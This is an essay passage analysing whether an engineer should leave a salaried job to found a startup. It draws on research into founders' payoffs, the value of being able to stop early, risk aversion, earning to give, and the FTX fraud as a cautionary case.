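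Five years after returning to employment, the Belgian former entrepreneurs earned 27% less than similar employees, almost the same gap as at the start. Shorter hours accounted for about 60% of the gap, and Mahieu and colleagues argue that former entrepreneurs chose them because they like flexible work. The other 40% came from a wage rate about 11% lower, which looks like a penalty from employers. This penalty was largest for people whose business had done badly compared with their earlier career. The lasting gap conflicts with Manso's finding that the gap closes quickly in the United States.

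Mahieu and colleagues studied only people who joined a new employer. They left out those who returned to their old one, for whom earlier work had found no wage penalty. For the engineer, a former manager who would take them back may therefore be worth more than preparing for job interviews. A formal promise of the old job is better still. Dillon and Stanton cite research finding that a Canadian reform encouraged more people to try self-employment by guaranteeing them their old jobs after a longer leave.

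If the 11% penalty applied to the engineer, it would cost those who stop early about $76,000 each over the remaining six years and reduce the startup's advantage from $319,000 to $259,000. The full 27% penalty would reduce it to about $173,000. Either penalty could last beyond the eight years. If the 11% penalty did, it would cost an average of about $12,400 a year from then on and use up the rest of the advantage in 21 years. The 27% penalty would use it up in less than six years.

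### The same option for employees

Employees who accept stock options instead of higher pay can also leave early. Ben Kuhn estimated the value of this freedom in a blog post. In his main example, a startup worth $10 million offers an employee options to buy 1% of its shares at a price that values the company at $2.5 million. The employee earns the options monthly over four years but loses them all by leaving in the first year. The job pays $50,000 a year less than a big company would. Kuhn assumes the startup's value grows by 8% a year on average, with very large swings, and the startup exits after seven years.

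Kuhn's program works backwards from the end of the four years. For each value the company might have near the end, it compares the pay lost by staying another month with the average value of the options that month would earn, and selects staying or leaving, whichever is worth more. It then uses those results to make the same comparison one month earlier, and so on back to the first day.

An employee who takes the offer and always stays for four years loses $50,000 on average, while one who leaves whenever staying stops being worthwhile gains $35,000. The freedom to quit adds between 30% and 100% to the value of the options, depending on the assumptions. An employee who never quits should refuse a pay cut above about $40,000 a year, while one who can quit might accept a cut of nearly $100,000.

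In this model, the typical employee should leave after 12 months, when the first quarter of the options has vested. Being able to leave early is an advantage over founding a company, because other people keep building the startup after the employee has left. Someone who does this at several startups ends up with a small stake in each, which spreads the risk in a way a founder can't.

Keeping the stake can be expensive, though. A commenter on Kuhn's post points out that most companies cancel options that a departing employee doesn't use within 90 days. Buying the first quarter of the shares in the example costs only $6,250, but the tax bill can be many times that if the company has done well, and the employee may have no way to sell shares to pay it. Kuhn assumes that an employee loses nothing by changing jobs, and warns that errors in valuing the startup are probably larger than the factor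 of two that the freedom to quit can add.

### Whether founders stop

An option to stop has value only if founders use it, and the overconfidence they show before starting could also keep them from quitting. Howell (2017), in *Learning from Feedback*, tested how founders respond to bad news, using 4,328 new companies in 96 competitions where founders present their plans to judges. Organizers privately told founders their rank in 35 of the competitions, and told them only whether they had won in the other 61. Companies that ranked higher were more likely to raise money and hire people later, so the rankings were informative.

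Howell compared lower-ranked losers who knew their rank with those who didn't, using the higher-ranked losers to correct for other differences between the competitions. Knowing its low rank reduced a company's chance of survival by about eight percentage points, from an average of roughly 35%. The share who gave up therefore rose by about 12%, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 26%. Among founders who gave up, those with a doctorate or a degree from a top business school, who probably had better jobs to go to, did so sooner.

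Founders therefore respond to bad news, but most of those who learned of a low rank did what they would have done anyway. A ranking by a few judges is weak evidence, so partly ignoring it is reasonable. The grades in the Canadian inventors' program were much more informative, yet about half of the inventors who received one of the two lowest grades continued, and few of those reached the market. Howell cites a later study by Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza as finding that inventors fail to respond to negative feedback. But inventors with better grades in the Canadian program were much more likely to continue, which suggests that they do respond to some extent.

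The resume data provide a direct check on the two-year assumption. Founders of failed venture-backed companies stayed an average of 4.62 years, compared with 3.2 years for failed founders in the reworked example. The table shows how the engineer's choice changes if stopping happens later or less often.

| Founders who fail | Startup's expected value minus the job's | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
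| 80% stop after two years | $319,000 | 0.71% |
| All stop after 4.62 years on average | $242,000 | 1.02% |
| 40% stop after two years | $189,000 | 1.24% |
| None stop before eight years | $60,000 | 1.76% |

Even founders who are slow to give up keep most of the value of the option to stop. To keep more of it, the engineer can decide before starting what must be true after two years to continue, such as having a certain number of paying customers, and tell someone who will hold them to it.

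Kerr and colleagues note that a few investors often decide whether a company continues, and that conflicts of interest and coordination problems affect their choices. Investors can end a promising company by refusing more money. They can also keep funding a company for years after the founder would have been better off in a job, because they hold shares in many companies and lose no wages.

After stopping, some founders who have what it takes never try again, while others who lack it do. *A Market for Lemons* (2017) links both errors to founders drawing the wrong lessons from their first company. The title is an economist's term for a market in which low-quality products drive out good ones. The paper applies this idea to people who start a second company.

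### Costs that the calculations leave out

The reworked example assumes that the engineer starts a new job on the day the company closes, but six months of searching would mean $57,500 in lost pay. The example also holds the salary constant for eight years, although Dillon and Stanton estimate that ten years of paid work raise an employee's pay by about 42%. If two years away left the engineer's pay about 8% behind that of colleagues who had stayed, the loss over the next six years would be another $55,000. A founder who stops may also lose savings put into the company, owe debts they personally guaranteed, and have to dismiss people who gave up their own jobs to join.

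Dillon and Stanton don't model any cost of returning to a job either, but their results give some indication of how large the missing costs might be. On average, trying self-employment pays slightly more than not trying it, yet only about 2% of employees make the move each year. To match that rate, their model has to treat becoming self-employed for the first time as being as bad as losing about $346,000. They think this figure includes the stress of building a business, a shortage of ideas, a dislike of uncertainty and the risk of having to change careers twice. It is larger than the engineer's $319,000 advantage, but it is an average over all the men in the survey, most of whom never worked for themselves. The figure would probably be much lower for someone who already has an idea and wants to pursue it.

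## Risk aversion and what the gamble is worth to one person

Because the engineer can stop early, the startup comes out $319,000 ahead of the job on average, but that advantage comes entirely from outcomes in which the founder becomes rich. If an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, the advantage shrinks or disappears.

### Diminishing marginal utility

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli worked out this idea in a 1738 Latin paper, which appeared in English in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an equal chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, but the poor man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price.

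Bernoulli's explanation was that people should value money by its utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person, rather than by the amount. A small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns, so a ducat is worth half as much to someone with twice the wealth. This is a form of diminishing marginal utility, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Adding up the small gains gives logarithmic utility, *u*(*w*) = ln(*w*), where *w* is wealth.

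To value a gamble, we average the utilities of its outcomes instead of the dollars, then find the sure sum that has the same utility. That sum is the certainty equivalent:

*u*(certainty equivalent) = the sum of probability × *u*(*w*) over all outcomes

A man who owns 100 ducats holds a ticket with an equal chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, so he will end up with either 20,100 ducats or 100. With logarithmic utility, that is as good as having √(100 × 20,100), or about 1,418 ducats, for certain, so the ticket is worth about 1,318 ducats to him. To someone with 100,000 ducats, it is worth about 9,545, close to its expected value of 10,000.

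Economists now use a family of curves that includes Bernoulli's:

*u*(*w*) = *w*^(1 − *σ*) / (1 − *σ*), or ln(*w*) when *σ* = 1

The coefficient of relative risk aversion, *σ*, determines how fast marginal utility, the value of an extra dollar, falls as wealth rises. Each doubling of wealth divides that value by 2^*σ*. When *σ* is 0, the person is risk-neutral. When *σ* is 1, an extra dollar loses half its value each time wealth doubles, and when *σ* is 2, it loses three quarters.

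### What the startup is worth to the engineer

Over eight fixed years, the startup leaves the engineer with $730,000 or, 2% of the time, $25,730,000. With logarithmic utility, its certainty equivalent is

730,000^0.98 × 25,730,000^0.02 ≈ $784,000

The job pays $1,170,000 for certain. The 2% chance of $25 million, which has an expected value of $500,000, is worth only $54,000 to this engineer, who has to give up $440,000 for it. For the startup to be as good as the job, the chance of success would have to be

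ln(1,170,000 / 730,000) / ln(25,730,000 / 730,000) ≈ 13.2%

instead of the 1.76% that is enough for a risk-neutral person.

The table repeats the calculation for other coefficients, and for an engineer who can stop after two years in 80% of failures.

| Coefficient | Worth, eight fixed years | Break-even chance | Worth, with early stopping | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,230,000 | 1.76% | $1,489,000 | 0.71% |
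| 0.5 | $881,000 | 5.4% | $1,158,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 | $784,000 | 13.2% | $1,050,000 | 5.3% |
| 2 | $744,000 | 38.7% | $991,000 | 17.6% |

Early stopping adds more than $240,000 to the startup's value at every risk-aversion coefficient. But at a 2% chance of success, the startup is worth more than the job only if the coefficient is below about 0.47 with early stopping, or about 0.05 without it.

Risk aversion also makes the size of the largest payoffs much less important. Multiplying the payoff by ten, to $250 million, would add $4.5 million to the startup's expected value but only about $37,000 to its certainty equivalent with logarithmic utility. At a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, even an unlimited payoff couldn't raise the startup's value over eight fixed years above $745,000. The chance of a substantial payoff therefore matters much more to a risk-averse engineer than the very heavy tail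 that makes the average founder payoff so hard to measure.

### Estimates from founders' actual payoffs

Hall and Woodward compared venture-backed founders' payoffs with a safe salaried job and found that a founder with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 would value the startup at only slightly more than zero at the outset. Azevedo and colleagues convert the detailed results to 2025 dollars. A founder who could earn $307,000 a year after tax elsewhere, and who had about $1.6 million in savings, would value the startup at $9.2 million if risk-neutral, $1.4 million with a coefficient of 0.9 and $317,000 with a coefficient of 2. If the outside job paid $581,000, the founder with a coefficient of 2 would value the startup at minus $950,000.

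These results use the older payoff data, which probably missed many failures. Azevedo and colleagues, using their own data, estimate that the first founder would value the startup at about minus $800,000 with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.9 and minus $1.2 million with a coefficient of 2.

For ordinary salaries they use a model in which the founder decides each year how much to spend and how much to save. The company may end in any year, and the founder then draws a payoff at random from the measured distribution and goes back to a job. Otherwise the founder works another year at startup pay. The founder cannot borrow against the shares. The value of being a founder with savings of *a* is

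*V*(*a*) = the largest possible value of *u*(*c*) + [*π* × E(*J*(*a*′ + *x*)) + (1 − *π*) × *V*(*a*′)] / (1 + *r*)

Here *c* is this year's spending, *π* is the 6.2% chance that the company ends, *x* is the payoff, *r* is the interest rate and E is the average over all possible payoffs. *J* is the value of having a given amount of savings and an ordinary job. Next year's savings, *a*′, are this year's savings with interest, plus startup pay, minus spending. Solving the model then gives the pay cut at which founding a company is exactly as good as keeping the job.

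| Yearly wage in the job, after tax | Risk-neutral | Coefficient 0.9 | Coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $51,000 | $350,095 | $17,911 | $5,351 |
| $115,000 | $350,095 | $28,197 | $10,110 |
| $246,000 | $350,095 | $42,313 | $17,547 |

The middle row describes someone almost identical to the engineer, with a $115,000 wage and $246,000 in savings. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.9, this person values the payoffs at 8.1% of their average and would accept about half of the engineer's $55,000 pay cut. With a coefficient of 2, they value the payoffs at 2.9% of their average and would accept less than a fifth of the $55,000.

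These figures are too low in one respect, because the founder in the model can't quit. A founder whose company is making no progress has to wait for it to close, which takes 16 years on average. In another respect the figures are too high for the engineer, because they describe founders who have already raised venture capital.

### Wealth

Wealthier people can take more risk in this kind of calculation, because the same pay cut is a smaller fraction of their wealth. The table gives the break-even chance of success for an engineer with logarithmic utility at different levels of savings.

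| Savings | Break-even, eight fixed years | Break-even, with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 13.2% | 5.3% |
| $1 million | 9.0% | 3.6% |
| $2.55 million | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| $5 million | 4.5% | 1.8% |

At a 2% chance of success, an engineer who can stop early needs about $4.1 million in savings for the startup to be as good as the job. An engineer who can't stop early needs about $85 million.

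The comparison depends on what counts as wealth. Bernoulli included the ability to earn, arguing that a beggar who makes ten ducats a year would hardly accept fifty in exchange for never begging or working again. If the engineer has 20 more years of work ahead at $115,000, that adds $2.3 million, and the third row applies instead of the first. The startup with early stopping is then only about $35,000 worse than the job. But living costs, which cancel out for a risk-neutral person, now count against the startup. If the engineer needs $40,000 a year to live on, the break-even chance over eight fixed years rises from 13% to 18%. Future pay is also a poor substitute for savings, because few lenders would let a founder borrow against it.

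Someone who wants to found a company can save first. In Wang, Wang and Yang's model of entry into entrepreneurship, the freedom to build up savings beforehand is quite valuable. Waiting also lets the engineer work on the idea in the evenings, but a good opportunity may disappear in the meantime.

Wealth doesn't reduce the problem in every model. In Newman's (2007) *Risk-Bearing and Entrepreneurship*, insurance contracts leave people enough risk to keep them working hard, so wealthier people have to bear more of it. The prospect of losing $100,000 would motivate someone with no savings but might hardly matter to a millionaire, who therefore needs a larger stake.

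### Better pay and selling shares early

Ewens and colleagues extended Hall and Woodward's model to include the raise founders get once they have a product, then calculated how much wealth a person needs before founding a venture-backed company is worthwhile. With startup pay fixed at $150,000 before tax, someone who earns $400,000 elsewhere needs $1.25 million, and someone who earns $600,000 needs $4.8 million. If pay rises once the company has a product, those amounts fall to $660,000 and $3.1 million. For the person who earns $600,000, starting with a finished product lowers the amount to $1.48 million. These amounts are probably too low, because the model uses payoffs from companies founded between 1987 and 2006, and newer data show smaller payoffs even for that period.

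Ewens and colleagues also tested the prediction that founders respond to how soon the raise arrives. From 2006, cloud computing let software and internet companies rent computers instead of buying them, so they could build products faster. In those industries, the number of founders whose previous jobs had probably paid more than $225,000 rose by over 70%, while it changed little in industries that cloud computing didn't speed up. The researchers estimated the earlier salaries from job titles, so the 70% is approximate, but the comparison between industries is good evidence that well-paid people care about the risk.

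Founders can also reduce their risk by selling some shares before the exit. In a theoretical model, Chen, Miao and Wang find that outside shareholders and an option to cash out make a company more valuable to its founder, because the founder's wealth depends less on that one company. The founder ends up with less money in the rare outcome where they would be rich and more in the common ones where they wouldn't.

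If the engineer still has a company after two years, its chance of success is 9.3%, so the engineer's stake has an expected value of about $2.3 million. Suppose investors then buy 21.6% of the stake for $500,000, the expected value of that portion. The table adds this sale to the other improvements for an engineer with logarithmic utility and an initial 2% chance of success.

| What the startup allows | Worth to the engineer |
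|---|---|
| Eight years at $60,000 | $784,000 |
| 80% of failures also stop after two years | $1,050,000 |
| Startup pay also rises to $115,000 after three years | $1,118,000 |
| The engineer also sells $500,000 of shares after two years | $1,205,000 |

With all three improvements, the startup is worth more than the job's $1,170,000, although the chance of success is still 2%. But at a coefficient of 2 it is worth $1,148,000, slightly less than the job. The last step is optimistic, because most two-year-old companies have no investors who want to buy the founder's shares. Investors may also worry that a founder with $500,000 in the bank will work less hard, or that a founder who wants to sell knows something bad about the company.

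### Insurance against the worst outcomes

Bernoulli applied the same method to insurance. A merchant is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles, and five in every 100 ships are lost. Insurance costs 800 rubles, well above the expected loss of 500. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should still buy it unless they have more than 5,043 rubles in other wealth.

The engineer can't insure against failure in this way, because failure is the usual outcome and the premium would be almost as large as the payment. But the engineer can protect against rare disasters, for example by buying health insurance or refusing to guarantee the company's debts personally. Suppose that, in the version with early stopping, such a disaster leaves five in 100 founders with $50,000 instead of $1,060,000. The startup's expected value falls by about $50,000, but its certainty equivalent with logarithmic utility falls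 by about $149,000, from $1,050,000 to $901,000, so preventing the disaster is worth about three times its expected cost.

Azevedo and colleagues show that a tax could also act as insurance. They analyze a system in which founders pay capital gains tax as their company's valuation rises, by selling shares to investors, and get the money back if the company later fails. The average founder's payoff falls from $5.6 million to $4.7 million, but the share of founders who receive anything rises from 12% to 44%. The pay cut a risk-neutral founder would accept falls from $350,000 to $290,000, while for a founder with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 it rises from $28,000 to $32,000. If founders could only deduct their losses from future gains, most failed founders would have no gains to deduct them from, and the insurance would largely disappear.

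### How risk-averse people are

The engineer's choice depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, which is hard to measure. Azevedo and colleagues use a median of 0.71, which the economist Raj Chetty inferred from how people's working hours respond to changes in pay. They base the differences between people on research using the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. The survey asks about hypothetical jobs, such as one with an equal chance of doubling the family's income for life or cutting it by a third.

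Someone who is indifferent between their current income and a job with an even chance of doubling it or cutting it by a third has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2. If they would be indifferent when the possible cut was a half, their coefficient is 1, because with logarithmic utility the utility gained from doubling income equals the utility lost from halving it.

For the engineer, the startup with early stopping beats the job only if they would accept an equal chance of doubling their lifetime income or losing two thirds of it. If they had to stay all eight years, they would need to accept an equal chance of doubling it or losing about 94%. If risk aversion varies across people as much as Azevedo and colleagues assume, about 29% of people would take the first gamble and about one in 5,000 the second. These shares are rough because people may answer a survey more boldly or more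 cautiously than they would act.

### Rabin's argument

Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) contains a well-known objection to explaining caution by diminishing marginal utility. Armendt gives Rabin's examples in *On Risk and Rationality*. Suppose a person would refuse an equal chance of winning $110 or losing $100, however rich they were. If diminishing marginal utility explains the refusal, they must also refuse an equal chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, even billions.

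A person who refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 gets no more utility from the next $110 than from the last $100. Each dollar of the gain is then worth, on average, at most 100/110 as much as each dollar of the loss, so marginal utility must fall by at least 9% over the $210 between the two outcomes. If the person would refuse the same bet at every level of wealth, marginal utility falls by at least another 9% over each further $210. After $21,000, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was worth at the start, so no prize can make up for a moderate loss.

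Armendt replies that someone can refuse the bet today and still judge that they would take it if they were $100,000 richer. If so, Rabin's conclusion about that person doesn't follow. The reply works for one person's preferences at one time, but it requires marginal utility to fall very steeply near the person's current wealth and much more slowly above it. It is hard to see why money itself would lose value that way. More probably, people dislike losses as such, measured from their current wealth, whatever it is.

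In another reply, described by Schechter (2006) in a paper also called *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Cox and Sadiraj argue that the problem disappears if utility depends on income rather than wealth. But this gives up the assumption behind the engineer's calculation, that only a person's final wealth matters. Replacing expected utility with another theory is not enough either. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to many alternatives, so some attitudes to risk may not fit any utility curve.

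Rabin's argument is a stronger objection to using small bets as evidence of risk aversion than to the engineer's calculation. Anyone with logarithmic utility and more than $1,100 would accept the bet to lose $100 or win $110. Refusing it with $1,170,000 would require a risk-aversion coefficient above 1,000, which is higher than anyone's large decisions support. The engineer should estimate their coefficient from choices about years of income and ignore how they feel about losing $100.

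### Why people found companies anyway

If the startup is usually worth less than the job to a risk-averse person, people who start companies may be unusually willing to take risks. On the assumptions above, 29% of people have a low enough risk-aversion coefficient to choose the startup with early stopping, far more than the share who ever start one. But economists often find that entrepreneurs are about as risk-averse as other people, so willingness to take risks can't be the whole explanation.

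Founders may also be mistaken about their odds. An engineer with logarithmic utility who can stop early needs a 5.3% chance of success for the startup to match the job. If their true chance is 2% and they overrate it as much as the business owners in the 1985 survey did, they will think it is 5.8% and choose the startup. Normal optimism can therefore lead a person with ordinary risk aversion to choose a gamble that is worth $120,000 less to them than the job.

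Someone might give up the same $120,000 for something other than money. With early stopping, founders spend an average of 3.3 years on the company, so someone who values running it at about $36,000 a year would be right to choose the startup.

Some founders may know that their odds are better than average. Azevedo and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because even among companies that reached a valuation of $100 million, 32% ended up worthless. They also argue that founders who expected success would keep larger stakes, but in the data, founders of more valuable companies own less. The second argument is weak, because successful companies raise more money, which dilutes their founders.

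An economist who knows only that someone founded a company can't tell which of these reasons applied. The engineer can partly find out by asking themselves whether they would still found the company if they knew the chance of success was 2%.

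## Taking risks with money meant for others

An engineer who would found the company even knowing it had a 2% chance of success might be planning to give most of the money away. Risk aversion sharply cuts the startup's value to someone who would keep the money, because one person soon runs out of good uses for $25 million. A charity that vaccinates children runs out much more slowly, so risk aversion should cut the startup's value less for an engineer who plans to donate.

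This reasoning is common in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Some "earn to give", choosing well-paid work so they can donate more. In 2012, Carl Shulman's *Salary or startup?*, published by 80,000 Hours, made the first full case that such people should take riskier careers.

### The argument for risk neutrality

The argument has four steps:

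1. Money that people spend on themselves does them less and less good as they get richer.
2. Donated money keeps most of its value as the amount grows, as long as the donor is small compared with the cause. A tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child.
3. A donor can therefore treat a 1 in 10 chance of giving $10,000 as about as good as giving $1,000 for certain.
4. Most people judge a career by what it will do for their own spending, so they undervalue careers with skewed payoffs. A donor should be willing to take some of the careers they turn down.

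Shulman supported the last step with early results from Hall and Woodward, in which ordinary risk aversion cut the value of founders' payoffs by about 90%. Shulman suggested that a software engineer who would have donated $10,000 from a salary could instead found a company and promise to donate, for example, half of any proceeds above $10 million. After allowing for risk, the founder's own spending would be about as good as before, and the expected donation would be far larger.

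### The engineer as a donor

To test this on the engineer's choice, we separate the money the engineer keeps from the money they give away. In the table, we assume a 2% chance of success, the freedom to stop after two years, and logarithmic utility for the money the engineer keeps. The last column shows the most the engineer could donate from the salaried job and still be as well off as the founder.

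| Kept from the $25 million | Expected donation | Startup's worth to the engineer | Equivalent gift from the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $0 | $1,050,000 | $120,000 |
| $17.5 million (Shulman's example) | $150,000 | $1,043,000 | $127,000 |
| $5 million | $400,000 | $1,019,000 | $151,000 |
| $1 million | $480,000 | $995,000 | $175,000 |

The engineer gives up little of value under Shulman's example plan, because $17.5 million is nearly as useful to one person as $25 million. But the plan produces only $23,000 more for charity than the job would, a small gain given how uncertain the estimate is. Keeping $5 million and giving away $20 million works much better, with an expected donation of $400,000, compared with the $151,000 the engineer could give by donating about 16% of their pay.

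An engineer with this plan needs a 0.86% chance of success for the startup to produce the larger donation. A fully risk-neutral person would need 0.71%, and someone who keeps everything would need 5.3%, so a donor who gives away most of a large payoff should be close to risk-neutral. The freedom to stop still matters a lot. If the engineer had to stay for eight years, the startup's expected donation would still be $400,000, but the engineer could give $409,000 from the job and be just as well off.

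### Whether the cause can use the money

The table counts every donated dollar equally. Tomasik (2013), who writes about reducing suffering, thinks this is roughly right for large charities and wrong for small ones. A new charity's first money determines whether it exists, and its first employees are often much better than the ones it could hire next. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would do only 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million. On the utility curves used for the engineer, that corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient between 0.10 and 0.17, much closer to risk neutrality than most people are with their own money.

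How quickly returns diminish depends on how much other money the cause has. The table shows the certain gift that would do as much good as the engineer's 2% chance of giving $20 million, if each doubling of a cause's total funding adds the same amount of good.

| Other money the cause will have | Equivalent certain gift |
|---|---|
| $1 million | $63,000 |
| $10 million | $222,000 |
| $100 million | $365,000 |
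| $1 billion | $396,000 |

The startup does more good than the $151,000 gift from the job if the cause will have more than about $4.3 million from other people. Global health easily meets this condition, but a new research field with three employees may not. A donor willing to support several causes can also move on to the next when the first has enough, so the returns fall more slowly.

People who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about how fast the returns fall. In *Against much financial risk tolerance*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one side argued that a donor who supports a set of poor households should be as cautious as those households would be. A critic replied that donors with more money can help more households, so the value of a dollar falls much more slowly. The critic has the better argument for cash transfers to very poor people, because there are far more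 of them than donors can reach. The argument is weaker for causes where donors must first find the next good project.

A donor who gives extra weight to bad outcomes might also prefer a guaranteed gift to a risky one, even if every dollar did the same amount of good. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* discusses recent challenges to the assumption that a rational or moral person has to maximize expected utility.

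### When donors' fortunes rise and fall together

Even a small donor should worry about risks that other donors share. Tomasik imagines a charity that prevents one unit of suffering per dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 units per dollar after that. If it raises $110 million in a good year, another dollar prevents 0.9 units. If a crash cuts its income to $90 million, another dollar prevents a full unit. A donor who gives only in good years therefore does about 10% less good per dollar than one who gives in bad years. The effect is real, because donations can fall along with the stock market. Donations to Yale fell by 28% in 2008–2009, while the market fell by 38%. But Tomasik doubts that the effect is large.

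The same applies to donors in the same industry. Suppose two donors each have a 3% chance of earning $10 million from a startup. If they join the same company, their cause has a 3% chance of getting anything. If they join separate companies whose results are independent, the chance is 5.9%. The expected donation is the same, but a cause that mainly needs its first $10 million is much better off in the second case.

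A founder's risk is mostly specific to one company, which makes it a good risk for a donor to take. Both sides of the forum debate accepted some version of this for founders. But technology startups as a group tend to do well when share prices are high, and the movement's largest fortunes came from technology and cryptocurrency, both of which did badly in 2022. One side concluded that donors without startups should invest especially cautiously to balance founders' risks. The critic thought that donors as a whole should still take more risk than ordinary investors, partly because the needs of very poor people have little to do with stock markets in rich countries.

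### What a salaried donor could do instead

The argument for risky careers partly applies to risky investments too, which anyone with a salary can make. Suppose the engineer keeps the job and invests the extra $55,000 a year in shares that return 7% a year on average. After eight years, the account holds an average of $564,000, compared with $440,000 without returns. For a risk-neutral donor who can stop early, this raises the startup's break-even chance from 0.71% to 1.0%. Borrowing to invest would raise it further, although a crash could then wipe out the account. Shares also expose the donor to the same risk that other donors already have, while the startup's risk is mostly separate from theirs.

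If the salaried donor's employer fully matches donations, the $151,000 gift in the first table becomes $302,000, which removes most of the startup's advantage. The salaried donor can also give every year, which matters because some charities will have to close if they don't get money now.

Tomasik's *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup*, from around 2015, tries to combine such considerations. It starts from Hall and Woodward's payoffs, which average about $6 million in shares per founder in 2006 dollars. It assumes that an attempt to raise venture capital takes a year and a half and succeeds 30% of the time, so a founder needs five years on average. The company then runs for another 54 months, and the founder takes home $50,000 a year throughout. The calculator counts payoffs above $50 million at only 70% of their size, because most people can guess that they aren't the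 most talented founders. It also counts each additional donated dollar for less than the one before.

With these settings, a startup does slightly more good per hour than a salaried job. Tomasik warns that other plausible settings easily reverse the result, and the 30% is a guess. At 10%, a founder would need 15 years to raise money, and the average value of the shares per year of work would fall from about $630,000 to $310,000. Using the newer payoff data would also cut that average by more than half. Either change would probably put the salary ahead. But including the founder's freedom to stop, which the calculator leaves out, would move the result back towards the startup.

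### Whether founders give what they planned

The engineer's $400,000 expected donation depends on a promise to give away $20 million several years from now. If the engineer is less than 38% likely to keep that promise, charity gets more on average from the $151,000 gift. Someone who donates from a salary every year can't put off the whole decision. A founder can reduce the problem by moving shares into a charitable fund early, while they are worth little and easy to give up.

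Some people argue the opposite, that founders will give a larger percentage once they are rich. Suppose ten people earn $100,000 each and donate 10%, for a total of $100,000. If they all take risks instead, nine end up with $50,000 and one with $550,000, so their total income is unchanged. Eight of the nine still give 10%, the ninth gives nothing, and the rich one gives half, so donations rise to $315,000.

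The increase comes entirely from the assumption that the rich person gives half, not from the risk. All ten could have kept their jobs and given 32%, which would raise $320,000. Each would keep $68,000 for certain, instead of an 80% chance of $45,000, a 10% chance of $50,000 and a 10% chance of $275,000. Most people would prefer the $68,000. Still, if people won't give 32% of an ordinary salary but will give half of a fortune, the risky careers raise more money.

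### Harm to other people, and the collapse of FTX

All of these calculations assume that the worst result of a failed company is that charity gets nothing. Sam Bankman-Fried's career shows that the result can be much worse. He founded FTX, once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. In a 2022 interview, 80,000 Hours introduced him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects.

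In the interview, Bankman-Fried said that doing more good never becomes less valuable, and guessed that the world could absorb at least $100 billion before good uses for money ran out. He agreed with the interviewer that betting $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for someone spending it on themselves, but not so crazy for an altruist. But the bet returns $10 billion on average, so a risk-neutral donor would gain nothing by taking it, and any diminishing returns would make it a bad bet. If the causes had another $10 billion and each doubling of funding did equal good, the bet would do only as much good on average as a certain $7.3 billion.

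The introduction to the interview also recommended a 10% chance of donating $15 billion over a certain $1 billion. On the same assumption about doublings, the gamble is better only if the causes have more than about $11.5 billion from other sources. The interviewer later withdrew the advice and leaned towards the certain $1 billion, reasoning that $15 billion would multiply the funding for these causes by between two and five. That implies other funding of $3.75 billion to $15 billion, and the certain $1 billion is better over most of that range.

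FTX collapsed in November 2022. Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, reports that the trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Bankman-Fried had reassured customers that their money was safe while spending it on property, political donations and investments. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

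On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the jury should have heard evidence that the investments were sound and would have repaid everyone in time. The appeals court rejected this argument in June 2026, so a good expected value was no legal defense for taking the money. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges said that customers were defrauded as soon as their money went to his trading firm, Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it.

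Even a very small chance of harm on this scale can outweigh a career's expected benefits. In the first table, the engineer who keeps $5 million gives $249,000 more on average than an equally well-off donor in the job. If a dollar lost by other people counts as much as a dollar donated, a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $249 million in losses would cancel that advantage, as would a 1 in 44,000 chance of losses as large as FTX's. An ordinary software company that holds no customer money could hardly do so much damage. Its investors also know they will probably lose what they put in, whereas FTX's customers had not agreed to such a risk.

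One lesson people have drawn from FTX is that expected-value reasoning is itself dangerous. Caution about losing money also protects other people, and someone who has learned to see caution as a mistake may drop it when the money isn't theirs. If only the total amount of good matters, it isn't obvious why someone should bet only their own money. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that Bankman-Fried's willingness to embrace "naive maximising" contributed to the decisions behind the collapse.

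The other lesson is that Bankman-Fried applied sound reasoning badly. An honest expected-value calculation would have included the losses to customers and the damage to causes that relied on FTX's money, and it would have allowed for diminishing returns at the scale of billions. Fraud would be wrong even if the calculation had favored it. *Be more ambitious*, an 80,000 Hours article, advises readers to change or rule out options that might do serious harm before they aim high. 80,000 Hours stands by most of its advice, but it now makes such warnings more prominent, uses Bankman-Fried as a negative example, and is more skeptical of highly ambitious earning to give.

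The second lesson is right about the arithmetic, since nothing in Shulman's argument supports betting with customers' deposits. But the first is a fair warning about people who use the argument. Founders already overrate their chances of success, and a founder who believes that a bet will fund great good has a further reason to underrate the harm. We can't judge how often this happens from Bankman-Fried's case, because we know about him only because he became so rich and failed so badly. The engineer can guard against this error by being risk-neutral only about donations from their own gains, and by refusing from the start to bet customers' money, whatever the expected value.

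## Whether an average can guide a choice made once

The usual reason for choosing the option with the highest expected value is that results tend towards the average over many choices. An engineer who founds only one company in a lifetime, or perhaps a few, may never get close to that average, even if they are risk-neutral about every dollar they give away. They need another reason to choose by expected value.

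### The long-run argument

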